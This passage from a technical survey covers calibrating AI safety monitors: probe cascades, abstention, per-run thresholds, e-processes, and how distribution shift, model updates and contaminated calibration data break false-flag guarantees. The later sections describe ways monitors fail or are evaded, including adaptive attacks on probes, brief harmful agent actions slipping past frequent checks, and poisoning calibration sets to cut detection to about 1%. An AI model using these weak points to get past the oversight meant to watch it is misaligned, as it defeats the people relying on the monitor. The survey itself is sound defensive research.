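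The system needed about one fortieth of the computation of a single classifier that reads every exchange. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1% of what running the model takes. An earlier cascade used a small language model in place of the probe. It escalated about 10% of traffic, but the small model accounted for 77% of the computation because it read everything. Replacing it with a probe, which needs almost no computation, cut the cascade's total to about one eighth.

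Cunningham and colleagues paid people to try to break each version. In about 198,000 attempts on the final system, they found one serious vulnerability (0.005 per thousand attempts). They found five in 569,000 attempts on the earlier cascade (0.009 per thousand). With so few vulnerabilities, the difference could easily be luck. Even if the final system were no better than the earlier cascade, testers would find at most one about half the time. The final system refused slightly more traffic than the earlier cascade (0.050% against 0.036%).

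A company can give this kind of cascade a conformal guarantee by calibrating it as a whole. It fixes the escalation threshold and the weights, gives every request that isn't escalated the lowest possible score, and sets the flag threshold from the final scores of harmless requests, as it would for a single score. The limit on the false-positive rate then covers both stages together, so the company doesn't have to add up their separate errors.

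### Errors made with confidence

Abstention can prevent only those errors that fall between the thresholds. Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, state the condition exactly. Let $a$ be the accuracy without abstention, and suppose a confidence threshold keeps a share $k_{\text{right}}$ of the correct verdicts and a share $k_{\text{wrong}}$ of the incorrect ones. The accuracy among the remaining verdicts is

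$$\frac{a\,k_{\text{right}}}{a\,k_{\text{right}}+(1-a)\,k_{\text{wrong}}},$$

which exceeds $a$ only if $k_{\text{right}}>k_{\text{wrong}}$. If a monitor is right 80% of the time and the threshold keeps 90% of its correct verdicts and 30% of its errors, accuracy rises to 92%. If it keeps 90% of both, accuracy stays at 80%, and the abstentions have achieved nothing.

Gu and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by sampling several solutions to each problem and comparing the answers. A simple majority vote was right 82.3% of the time. Weighting the votes by a quality score raised this to 87.4%, and abstaining on the least certain problems (fewer than 5%) raised accuracy on the rest to 90.1%. More than 60% of the withheld answers must therefore have been wrong, so the abstentions were well chosen. Weighting the votes improved accuracy more than abstaining did.

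Errors can be much harder to catch than in this example. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model and the same model after further training to make it an assistant. They counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. The assistant models gave 10 to 35 times as many confident wrong answers as their base models. For Qwen3-8B, the number rose from 50 to 1,768.

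This increase is partly because the trained models were confident more often in general. For a company that abstains below 0.95, the error rate among the confident answers matters more. Calculated from the published counts, that rate was 2.6% to 3.9% for the base models and 10% to 26% for the assistants. A stricter threshold might lower it but would mean more abstentions. Huang and colleagues found that asking again wouldn't help much. When they sampled ten more answers to each question that an assistant had confidently got wrong, the assistant kept giving the same false answer in 68% of cases. Semantic entropy, which relies on such samples disagreeing, had an AUROC of 0.78 for the base models but only 0.51 for the assistants. The assistants' score is much worse than the 0.75 to 0.88 that Phillips and colleagues measured on trivia questions, so the result may depend on the models and on how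 the researchers chose the questions.

These are factual questions, and a model that invents a birthplace may not be overconfident about whether a request is harmful. A second source of evidence can sometimes catch a monitor's confident errors, which a better threshold can't do. Shin and Kim combined an image classifier's top probability with a measure of how unusual the image's internal features were for the predicted class. In 382 of 385 combinations of classifier and altered test images, excess AURC was at least as good as with the probability alone. The gains were small for classifiers whose confidence already ranked errors well. For two versions of one network on unaltered images, AUROC rose by 0.42 percentage points for the version with the poorer confidence score and by 0.08 for the other.

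A company also can't learn from its review queue about harmful requests that the monitor confidently cleared, because those requests never enter the queue. It has to review a random sample of cleared requests as well. Under Chow's rule in the normal example, 18 of about 7,290 cleared requests are harmful, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about two or three.

### Who bears the abstentions

Abstention can also help some groups of people much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, trained ordinary classifiers on five data sets in which a misleading clue usually gives the right answer. One task was to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays. Patients with this condition often have a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube and overlook patients who have not been treated yet.

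Average accuracy rose on all five data sets as the classifiers abstained more. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group, but from 77% to 95% for the next worst. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, the classifier was wrong on more than half of the worst group before it abstained at all, and its accuracy on that group fell as it abstained more. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric confidence distributions, abstention raises accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and lowers it in one that starts below. Accuracy falls in the lower group because the classifier abstains on its few low-confidence predictions and keeps the confident ones, which are mostly wrong.

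Training the classifier to do well on the group it handled worst removed most of the problem, and abstention then improved accuracy for that group on all five data sets. This training requires knowing which group each training case belongs to. Abstentions also burden people, and Jones and colleagues left open how to judge whether the abstentions themselves are fair.

The company's screen can burden some users much more than others. In the normal example with conformal thresholds, suppose harmless requests from security researchers score one standard deviation higher than other harmless requests, and the researchers are too few to affect the thresholds. The screen then flags 9% of their harmless requests instead of 1%, and abstains on 65% instead of 35%. If abstention means a quick second check, the researchers mostly lose time. If it means a block, the company turns away 74% of their harmless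 requests, even though its overall false-flag rate stays near 1%. Calibrating a separate threshold for verified researchers would bring their false-flag rate back to 1%. But if harmful requests from these accounts score no higher than other harmful requests, the screen would flag only 9% of them, down from 37%.

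## Keeping the false-flag rate when a monitor checks many times

So far the company's screen has judged each request once. A monitor that follows a conversation or an AI agent usually checks again after every message or action, and each check is another chance to flag something harmless. Call one whole conversation or agent task a run. If a harmless run has $n$ independent checks, and each one wrongly flags it with probability $p$, the probability of at least one false flag is

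$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

| Checks in the run | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% per check | 1% | 4.9% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 5% per check | 5% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 99.4% |

Real checks are rarely independent, because consecutive checks read mostly the same text. Without independence, as Gao notes, the false-flag rate per run can lie anywhere between $p$ and the smaller of $np$ and 100%. With ten checks at 5% each, the rate per run is 5% if the same harmless runs set off every check, and 50% if each check flags a different 5% of runs. More data on single checks can't narrow this range, because the rate per run depends on how the checks within a run vary together.

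The company could divide its target by the number of checks, which keeps the overall false-flag rate within the target however the checks are related. For a 1% limit over 100 checks, each check would get 0.01%. But setting a separate threshold this strict for each check takes at least 9,999 harmless runs, and the thresholds will be far too cautious if false flags cluster in a few runs.

### Choosing what counts as one case

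Before calibrating the monitor, the company has to choose the unit for its false-flag rate, which depends on what a flag triggers. If a flag sends one message to a reviewer, the natural unit is the message. If it ends an agent's task, the unit is the task. If the company suspends an account at the first flag, the unit is all of a user's activity over a period such as a month. At a false-flag rate of 1% per conversation, the company would then suspend 26% of harmless users who have 30 conversations a month, assuming false flags are independent across conversations.

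One task can also include several runs. In Gao's test with planted instructions, each case was ten attempts at the same task, which suits a system that may retry. He warns that the result doesn't estimate the error rate of an agent that tries each task once. If the company chose the unit after seeing the results, it could pick whichever made the rate look acceptable.

### Calibrating on the highest score in each run

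Once the unit is fixed, the split conformal procedure needs only one change. Suppose the unit is a run.

1. Freeze the score and the schedule of checks.
2. Collect $n$ complete harmless runs, without letting the monitor interrupt them.
3. Record the highest score in each run, $M_i=\max_j S_{ij}$, where $j$ counts the checks.
4. Take the $k$-th smallest of these maxima as the threshold $t$, with $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as before.
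5. Flag a new run the first time a check scores above $t$.

The monitor flags a run if and only if the run's maximum score is above $t$. The earlier proof therefore applies to these maximums, one per run, as long as whole runs are exchangeable. Scores within a run can depend on each other in any way, because the proof uses only each run's maximum. The monitor can flag a run as soon as one score is above $t$, since the maximum will then be above $t$ too.

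The minimum sample sizes now apply to the number of runs. If the company has 2,000 scores from 40 runs, it has 40 calibration cases. That is enough for a 5% limit on average, but a 5% limit with 95% confidence requires 59.

Checking more often raises the threshold, which makes a brief harmful action harder to detect. Suppose harmless scores are independent and normal with mean 0, and an agent takes a single harmful action whose score has mean 3. With a 1% false-flag limit per run, the monitor detects the action 75% of the time if it checks once, 46% if it checks ten times, and 24% if it checks 100 times. If the harm lasted for five of the 100 checks, the monitor would detect it about 74% of the time.

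Long runs strongly affect the threshold because they have more chances to produce a high score. Suppose 90% of harmless runs have 10 independent checks and 10% have 200. With a 1% limit on false flags across all runs, the monitor flags 0.35% of the short runs and 6.8% of the long ones. The long runs account for two thirds of the false flags and raise the threshold above what the short runs need. The company can't set a separate threshold for each final length, because nobody knows at the start how long a run will be. It can calibrate separately by something known at the start, such as the type of task, or cap the number of checks. The calibration runs must also be as long as the runs in use. If they all end after 50 actions, their maximum scores can't be used to set a threshold for runs of 500 actions.

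### Thresholds that change during a run

A constant threshold can also work poorly if harmless scores drift between checks. Suppose they average 0.1 at the first check and 0.4 at the fiftieth, with a typical spread of 0.05 at both. A constant threshold has to be above about 0.5 to limit false flags at the fiftieth check, so a score of 0.35 at the first check would not be flagged, even though it is five spreads above the average for that check.

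Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, describe a time-varying threshold called a functional conformal band. The average score of harmless runs at each check, $\mu_j$, gives the band its shape, and the spread, $\sigma_j$, gives it its width. The monitor flags the run when

$$S_j>\mu_j+q\,\sigma_j,$$

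where $q$ comes from a conformal calibration. If the company estimates $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ on separate runs, it can calibrate $q$ on the maxima of $(S_j-\mu_j)/\sigma_j$, and the proof above still holds. The estimates are least reliable for late checks, which few runs reach.

### Evidence as a gambler's winnings

Another approach adds up evidence over the run instead of waiting for one extreme score. Its main tool is the e-process, which *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) explains as a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with one unit and bets at each check that something is wrong. If nothing is wrong, the odds keep the wealth from growing on average, so high wealth is evidence of a problem.

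For example, suppose a check looks suspicious 10% of the time in harmless runs and 40% of the time in harmful ones. The monitor multiplies the wealth by $0.4/0.1=4$ after a suspicious check and by $0.6/0.9=2/3$ after any other check. In a harmless run, the average factor is $0.1\times4+0.9\times\tfrac23=1$. For a 5% limit, the monitor flags the run when the wealth reaches $1/0.05=20$. Two suspicious checks bring it to at most 16. A third triggers the flag if at most two unsuspicious checks came before it.

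The limit holds however long the run lasts. If the gambler stops on reaching 20, the average wealth over harmless runs is still at most 1, so at most one harmless run in twenty can reach 20. Statisticians call this Ville's inequality. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) applies it to automatic control, using a running product of evidence to limit the chance of any false alarm in an episode.

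E-processes are especially useful for streams with no set end, which have no final maximum to calibrate on. *Who Drifted* (2026) compares ways to detect a change in a stream of evaluation results. A standard test repeated on a sliding window, without correction for the repetition, gave a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams on one data set and 67% on another. An e-process did so in at most 3%. On a single stream, however, the e-process must never be reset to its starting value of one, because every restart creates a new chance of a false alarm.

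The weakness is that the odds must be fair at every check, given everything earlier in the run. In the example, even if 10% of all harmless checks look suspicious, those checks may cluster in a few harmless runs. The wealth in those runs can then grow quickly, and the 5% limit may fail. Calibrating on maxima doesn't need this assumption.

### Single thresholds compared with sequential tests

*E-valuator* (2025) turns any score into an e-process. Its wealth is the probability of the scores so far in a failing run divided by their probability in a successful run. These probabilities are unknown, so the method trains a classifier for each step to estimate their ratio.

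*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer et al., July 2026) tested whether this added complexity is worthwhile by comparing two versions of e-valuator with two monitors that each use a single threshold and flag a run the first time it crosses that threshold. One threshold comes from conformal risk control, with a loss of 1 if any step of a safe run raises an alarm, which is equivalent to calibrating on maxima. The other uses an upper confidence bound.

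The "anytime" version of e-valuator raises an alarm when the estimated wealth reaches $1/\alpha$. The other version, "PAC" (probably approximately correct), sets its threshold from the highest estimated wealth in each held-out successful run. This version also calibrates on maxima, but it uses a different score, so the comparison with single thresholds is partly a comparison of scores.

In the mathematics experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Mistral 7B solved problems step by step. Haiku answered 90% correctly and Mistral 26%. A separate model trained to check mathematical steps scored each step. Like the single thresholds, the PAC version kept false alarms within its limit. The anytime version exceeded its limit on Mistral's solutions at targets of 5% and 10%, presumably because the estimated ratios were not accurate enough. The anytime version also detected the most wrong solutions at strict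 targets, but exceeding the limit gives a monitor an unfair advantage in that comparison. The PAC version and the upper-confidence threshold detected about the same number of wrong solutions.

The single thresholds raised alarms about halfway through a wrong solution, and the e-valuators considerably later. An early alarm saves computation and reduces a user's exposure to a bad answer. But each monitor's average delay covers only the wrong solutions it detected. If the e-valuators were late to catch some hard cases that the thresholds missed, those detections would make their average delay look worse.

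The results were similar in the harmful-output experiments. One data set contained conversations in which people tried to provoke a model. The monitors used the safety classifier Llama Guard, which reread the conversation after each turn, and the PAC version had the highest detection rate. The other data set, FineHarm, contained single exchanges, and the monitors used a classifier trained to score every token. The single thresholds had the highest detection rate on this set. The e-valuators also kept false alarms under control on both data sets, but the single thresholds were again faster. Sequential tests may still be useful, but a company should have a reason for choosing one over a threshold that needs no extra training.

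Schirmer and colleagues also tried a score that takes almost no compute: the lowest log-probability Mistral assigned to any token in each step of its solutions. At a false-alarm target near 30%, the monitors detected only about half of the wrong solutions with this score, compared with more than 90% with the step-checking model. Changing the score made far more difference than changing the calibration method.

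### A robot monitor that can decline to set a threshold

Podolinsky and colleagues monitored robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their probe reads the model's activations at every step and estimates whether the robot is about to fail. A recurrent network with 6.6 million parameters combines the steps, so the probe is not linear.

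The researchers wanted to guarantee both a limit on alarms in successful attempts and a minimum share of failures that the probe detects by the time the failure becomes apparent. An alarm after a robot has dropped the bowl counts as a miss. For each of 181 possible thresholds, they counted the successful attempts with an alarm and the failed attempts without a timely alarm, then used exact binomial tests to decide whether both rates met their targets. This method, called Learn-then-Test, accepts a set of thresholds that all meet both targets with 90% confidence, or sets no threshold if none passes.

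They ran 14 simulated experiments with different splits of the tasks. The table compares Learn-then-Test with two methods that always set a threshold, at a false-flag target of 20%. Learn-then-Test also had to guarantee 35% early detection, and its results in the last four columns cover only the experiments in which it set a threshold.

| Method | Thresholds set | Average false-flag rate | Early detection | Target met, familiar tasks | Target met, new tasks |
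|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-Test | 7 of 14 | 10.4% | 58.1% | 100% | 71% |
| Calibration on maxima | 14 of 14 | 19.2% | 72.9% | 57% | 21% |
| Functional band | 14 of 14 | 18.0% | 54.4% | 79% | 21% |

The averages and the early detection figures are for familiar tasks. On these tasks, the time-varying band detected fewer failures in time than the constant threshold, so a band that follows the shape of the scores is not always better.

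Podolinsky and colleagues argue that methods that always return a threshold can give "a false sense of safety". This is a little unfair as a criticism of calibration on maxima, which guarantees only the average rate over calibration sets, and the average of 19.2% is within the target. Even when the method works as intended, individual calibrations exceed the target almost half the time, as shown earlier with the Beta distribution. Podolinsky and colleagues did not test a high-probability threshold on the maxima, which would have been a fairer comparison.

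At false-flag targets from 15% to 50%, Learn-then-Test set no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 experiments. This is partly because the results reported for each false-flag target use the highest detection target that the method could certify in at least half of the experiments. At a 10% target, it set no threshold in any experiment. Each calibration set had only 66 to 90 successful attempts, and the search divided its error allowance among 40 starting points. A threshold could therefore pass at 10% only if it falsely flagged at most one attempt in the whole set and still detected enough failures.

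Declining is the right result when the data can't support the guarantee. But it doesn't show whether the company needs a better score or just more runs, and the company must still decide what the robot or agent may do without a working monitor.

### Abstaining in the middle of a run

A monitor with two thresholds can flag a run early, but it can't clear a run early, because the next action may be the harmful one. During the run, a score below the clear threshold means only that the agent may continue. The monitor can clear the run at the end if no score reached that threshold. To calibrate the clear threshold, the company takes the highest score from each harmful run and applies the earlier rule for the lower threshold. The company should count only scores up to the moment of harm. Otherwise, a high score an hour after the agent deletes a database would count as a detection.

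When the monitor abstains, the company can pause the agent and ask a reviewer. Timing matters much more here than for a single request, because if the first abstention comes after 90 of 100 actions, the reviewer can prevent only the last ten, and undoing the others may be impossible. So the company should place checks before actions it can't reverse.

Abstentions also accumulate over a run. If each check in a harmless run has an independent 2% chance of falling between the thresholds, 64% of harmless runs with 50 checks will need at least one review. Several abstentions in a row may be no more informative than one, since the same ambiguous sentence stays in the agent's context and keeps the score up. After a reviewer has approved that sentence, the monitor could send the run for review again only if the score rises further.

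A monitor can also cause its own repeated abstentions. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) presents a monitor, built using simulated engine data, for an agent that plans jet engine maintenance. A model predicts how many flight cycles an engine has left from a window of 30 cycles of sensor readings. The monitor compares each prediction with earlier ones for the same engine, and abstains if the predicted remaining life has risen, or has fallen too fast. A human planner then makes the decision.

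The monitor adds only accepted predictions to the engine's history. If a prediction changes for a good reason and the monitor rejects it, the history stays out of date, so the monitor may reject the next predictions too. The threshold therefore affects later scores. Consecutive windows also share 29 of their 30 cycles, so they are far from exchangeable.

They first calibrated a threshold on single windows, with a target of 5%, and then calibrated over whole runs. For the second calibration, they ran the monitor through every calibration run at each candidate threshold, measured the share of windows on which it abstained, and applied conformal risk control to those shares. A higher threshold doesn't always mean fewer abstentions, so they used the earlier repair for non-monotone losses, taking the highest share at each threshold or any higher one. The table gives the share of attack-free windows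 on which the monitor abstained.

| Predictions kept in the history | Calibrated on single windows | Calibrated on whole runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.0% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| 30 | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The first threshold already met the target with the longest history, so nothing changed. With the shortest history, the monitor abstained on at least a third of the windows for one engine in ten under the first calibration.

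The two calibrations also used different engines. Single-window calibration used ten engines observed until they failed, while whole-run calibration used 50 at a time from the test fleet, whose records stop earlier. Some of the improvement may come from having more engines, or more similar ones. In a simulation where every engine ran to failure, single-window calibration still missed the target, with an average false-flag rate of 9.8%, compared with 3.3% for whole-run calibration. However, the simulation also used ten engines for single-window calibration and 50 for whole-run calibration.

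The whole-run guarantee limits the average share of windows on which the monitor abstains. It doesn't limit the share of engines with any abstention, or the abstention rate on the worst engine. The looser thresholds also weaken detection somewhat. In the same simulation, they raised the share of healthy windows on which a hidden attacker could cause a false maintenance alarm from 7.6% to 12.3%. When there are too few runs for the target, the method never abstains, so it meets the abstention limit by accepting every prediction. Arunkumar and colleagues found this at a 1% target, which needs 99 runs, because they had only 50.

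### How stopping a run changes the later data

Stopping a run at the first flag doesn't weaken the false-flag limit for that run, because the limit only concerns whether the run is flagged at all. But if the run continues after a warning, a correction or a reviewer's message, its later scores come from a kind of run that the calibration set didn't contain. Gao makes a similar point about retries. A controller that stops at its first alarm prevents the attempts that would have followed, so the company has to test the controller separately.

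The label has to describe how the run would have gone without the monitor. *Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way for a monitor that stops coding agents. The monitor learns simple rules, for example that a tool has failed and the agent has repeated an earlier action, and bets on how often they apply. On a set of software repair tasks, it saved 34% of the tokens and raised the share of correct outputs from 18.3% to 21.6%. It also stopped 13.6% of the runs that didn't need intervention. If the share of correct outputs refers to the runs that were allowed to finish, these figures imply that the monitor stopped about 30% of the failing runs. The figures would fit a test with only 22 successful runs, of which the monitor stopped three, so the false-flag rate is quite uncertain.

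Once a monitor is live, the company can't see how the stopped runs would have ended. If it recalibrates each month on only the runs that finished without a flag, each new threshold will be lower than the last, because those runs' maximum scores are all below the old threshold. With a 1% target and plenty of data, the second threshold would flag 2% of all harmless runs and the twelfth would flag 11%, even though every calibration would appear to be correct.

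To avoid this, the company has to keep stopped runs in the calibration set if reviewers judge them harmless. It doesn't know how high their scores would have gone, but it can treat each one's maximum score as higher than that of any run that finished, which can only raise the threshold. If too many harmless runs were stopped, no finite threshold will meet the target rate. The company then needs new runs that the monitor scores without interrupting, in a test environment where harmful actions can't do damage.

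## When deployment differs from the calibration data

So far, every limit on the false-flag rate has assumed that new harmless cases are exchangeable with the harmless calibration cases. In practice, a company gains users, updates its model and rewrites its system prompt. Bista and colleagues give a bound for this situation. If $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between the harmless calibration cases and the harmless cases in use, then

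$$\Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{harmless})\le\alpha+\varepsilon.$$

The total variation distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one event:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\sup_A|P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

Scoring above a fixed threshold is one such event, so its probability can differ by at most $\varepsilon$ between the two groups. For the same reason, the limit of a high-probability threshold increases by $\varepsilon$.

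A small $\varepsilon$ is enough to push the false-positive rate well above a 1% target. Suppose a new customer's harmless requests make up 2% of all harmless traffic, and all of them score above the threshold. The false-positive rate rises from 1% to almost 3%. In the opening table of 10,000 requests, the screen would make 292 false flags instead of 98, and 65% of its flags would be false instead of 38%. If the target were 10%, the same customer would raise the rate only to 11.8%.

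The bound is a worst case, and the company usually can't compute it because it doesn't know $\varepsilon$. If harmless scores are normally distributed and all rise by half a standard deviation, $\varepsilon$ is 20%, so the bound is 21%, but the actual false-flag rate is 3.4%. Changes among low-scoring requests don't affect the rate. Measuring the false-flag rate directly is therefore more useful than estimating $\varepsilon$.

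### New users and new tasks

Bista and colleagues tested such a change by setting thresholds for a 1% false-positive rate on legitimate emails from one source and testing them on legitimate emails from another. The highest false-positive rate they report is 2.1%, for BERT. When GPT-4o's threshold was set on SpamAssassin emails, it flagged 0.8% of other SpamAssassin emails but 1.7% of Enron emails. When the threshold was set on Enron emails, it flagged none of the 801 SpamAssassin emails, so a shift can also make a threshold too strict.

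Claude's rates were 0.6% on SpamAssassin and 0.8% on Enron, whichever source supplied the calibration emails. This is probably because Claude used only eleven score values, so both calibrations led to the same threshold. It isn't evidence that coarse scores keep rates stable when the data changes, since GPT-4o's scores were just as coarse.

The table shows how each kind of change, including new harmless users, affects the error rates if the company keeps everything else the same.

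| Change | False-flag rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| New harmless users or tasks | Rises or falls | Same |
| New kinds of harm, or attackers who reword requests | Same | Usually falls |
| Harm becomes rarer | Same | Same |
| Model or system prompt update | Rises or falls | Rises or falls |
| High-scoring harmful cases in the harmless calibration set | Falls | Falls |
| High-scoring harmless cases missing from that set | Rises | Rises |

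Attackers who adapt to the monitor can therefore defeat it while the false-flag rate stays on target. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks on their probes. Recalibrating on harmless requests wouldn't help, because it changes only the threshold and the fault is in the monitor's score.

### Gao's audit of four benchmarks

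The results from Gao mentioned so far come from his October 2026 audit of four benchmarks, which cover high-stakes requests, refusals, planted instructions (AgentDojo) and agents that operate websites (ST-WebAgentBench). In ST-WebAgentBench, the monitor predicts whether the agent will fail at its task.

Gao asked whether each benchmark had enough harmless cases to set a threshold, whether the score separated the two classes well enough at that threshold, and whether the threshold carried over to new cases. He set thresholds to keep the false-positive rate within limits of 5% and 10% with 95% confidence, and required a detection rate of at least 80% at both limits. The table gives the results for the activation probes, with the share of harmless test cases flagged and the detection rate in the last two columns.

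| Benchmark | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | 5% limit | 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% / 50.0% | 2.0% / 64.6% |
| Refusals | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold |

None of the probes met the 80% requirement. Adding text features didn't change that, although it raised detection at the 10% limit to 74% for high-stakes requests and 78% for refusals.

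ST-WebAgentBench had too little data for either limit. The high-stakes benchmark had enough cases to set a threshold but not to set it precisely, so its 5% threshold was stricter than intended. More calibration data might have allowed a lower threshold and more detections.

For refusals, the main problem was that the probe did not separate them well from other requests. Gao also tried thresholds aimed directly at each target false-positive rate, with no margin for an unlucky calibration set. With a 5% target, the probe still detected only 74.8% of refusals. With a 10% target, it detected 81.3% but flagged 11.4% of the other requests.

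On AgentDojo, the threshold set for a 10% target exceeded that false-positive rate on the test cases. The threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, which should have kept the true false-positive rate below 8.9% with 95% confidence. But the probe flagged 14 of 75 harmless test cases, or 18.7% (95% interval: 11% to 29%), and the text monitor and the combined monitor each flagged 15. Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases were independent draws from one distribution, the probability of 14 or more false flags would be 0.17%, and concludes that the two sets differed.

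That calculation may overstate the evidence for a lasting shift. AgentDojo pairs user tasks with planted instructions, so several cases can share a task and have similar scores. Gao put different user tasks in the calibration and test sets, so chance differences between these small sets of tasks could explain some of the gap. Whatever the cause, the threshold's false-positive rate exceeded its limit on new tasks. The stricter 5% threshold, set from the same calibration cases, flagged none of the 75.

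The overall rate also hid differences between tasks. At the 5% limit, the text monitor flagged 2.7% of all harmless AgentDojo cases but 14.3% of those that used the messaging service Slack. The Slack figure represents only two flagged cases, too few to calibrate a separate threshold for Slack.

The audit has several limits. Gao had already seen results on the high-stakes and refusal benchmarks when he designed it. In the refusal test, 207 of the 969 requests also appeared in the training data, though leaving these out changed little. Two benchmarks also missed sample sizes he had set in advance. AgentDojo had too few harmful cases, and ST-WebAgentBench had 28 harmless test cases instead of 29.

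The AgentDojo results also depend heavily on treating ten attempts as one case. When Gao used only the first attempt, the text monitor's false-flag rate at the 10% limit was 8.8% instead of 20%, and its detection rate at the 5% limit was 36% instead of 5%. These figures come from just 34 harmless and 14 harmful cases. Both agent tests used one layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo covered a single type of attack. Gao doesn't claim that activation monitors fail in general, and results from four chosen benchmarks can't establish how often they fail.

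### Model updates

A model update changes the activations that a probe reads, even if users send the same requests. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained linear probes to recognise harmful prompts and set thresholds for a 1% false-flag rate. They then replaced the underlying model without changing the probes or thresholds. They studied 16 public updates, two of them on two data sets each, which gave 18 comparisons. The false-flag rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

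The false-flag rate rose most, from 1.0% to 15.1%, when the assistant version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version. The AUROC fell by less than 0.006. Detection rose from 40% to 79% because harmful prompts also scored higher. The table shows the updates from one released assistant to the next, which are closest to what a company with a working monitor would face.

| Update | False-flag rate, compared with before | Detection rate | AUROC |
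|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 2.3 times | 77% to 84% | 0.981 to 0.981 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B | 1.0 times | 74% to 70% | 0.979 to 0.975 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 times | 73% to 74% | 0.978 to 0.977 |

After the Mistral update, the company would see fewer false flags and might think the monitor had improved, although it now missed most harmful prompts. AUROC doesn't measure this, because adding the same amount to every score preserves their order but moves cases across the threshold. Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and spread of the harmless scores explained most of the changes in the false-flag rate.

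A company can check whether a model update has changed the false-flag rate, without new labels, by scoring its stored harmless prompts with the updated model and counting how many exceed the old threshold. Across the layers of the first nine comparisons, this count detected 94% of the cases in which the false-flag rate had at least doubled or halved, and raised no alarm in 89% of the other cases. A check based on drops in AUROC detected only 2% of the cases in which the rate had changed that much.

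Recomputing the threshold from the new scores of 1,000 stored prompts brought the average false-flag rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target, but it didn't always restore detection. After the update from the Mistral base model, the recalibrated monitor detected 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before. Shire and Kim drew the stored and test prompts at random from the same collections, so their result doesn't show that prompts stored a year ago still represent a company's traffic.

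When the stored set is small, the false-positive rate can land further from its target. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) recalibrated probes on 100 harmless prompts after fine-tuning had compromised the model. With a 5% target, the false-positive rates on other prompts ranged from 4% to 9%, about the spread that chance would produce with so few calibration prompts.

Some updates damage the ranking itself. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes in 2,520 combinations of model, monitoring task, update, layer and training sample. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of the combinations that involved fine-tuning, depending on the method. Quantisation, which stores the model's weights with fewer bits, caused such a drop in only 2%. Shire and Kim's rankings held up better, perhaps because they averaged over tokens, chose the best layer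 and trained on 3,200 prompts, whereas Duan's probes read only the last token of each prompt and trained on at most 700 examples.

Duan repaired damaged probes by realignment, which fits a map from the new activations back to the old ones using unlabelled prompts. Judged by AUROC, it worked in all 111 combinations that needed repair. But when Shire and Kim fitted such a map with ridge regression and kept the old threshold, the false-flag rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 comparisons. A company that realigns a probe should therefore recalibrate the threshold too.

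Moving a probe to a different model is harder still. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), detection at a 10% false-flag rate fell from 82% to 55% on one data set, and a calibration step raised it only to 64%.

### Mislabelled calibration cases

If a harmful case is mislabelled and included in the harmless calibration set, its score is usually high, which raises the threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that the false-flag rate then tends to stay below its limit, but can exceed it if the mislabelled cases score lower than the harmless ones.

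Harmful cases in the calibration data distort the threshold far more when they have high scores than when they have low ones. With 999 calibration cases and a 1% target, the threshold is the 10th largest score. If ten of the 999 are harmful cases with the highest scores, the threshold is above every harmless case, and the monitor misses nearly all harmful cases. If those ten have the lowest scores instead, the threshold is the 10th largest of 989 harmless scores, and the average false-flag rate rises only from 1% to 1.01%.

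Shire and Kim tested the damaging version as an attack. They replaced ten of 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the harmful prompts that the probe scored highest after the update. The recalibrated monitor then detected between 0.6% and 1.7% of harmful prompts. The conformal limit still held because the monitor flagged almost nothing.

The company can correct for mislabelling if it knows how common it is. Suppose a share $\eta$ of the calibration set is actually harmful, and a share $d(t)$ of those cases scores above $t$. If $G(t)$ is the share of the whole set above $t$, the share of truly harmless cases above $t$ is

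$$\frac{G(t)-\eta\,d(t)}{1-\eta}.$$

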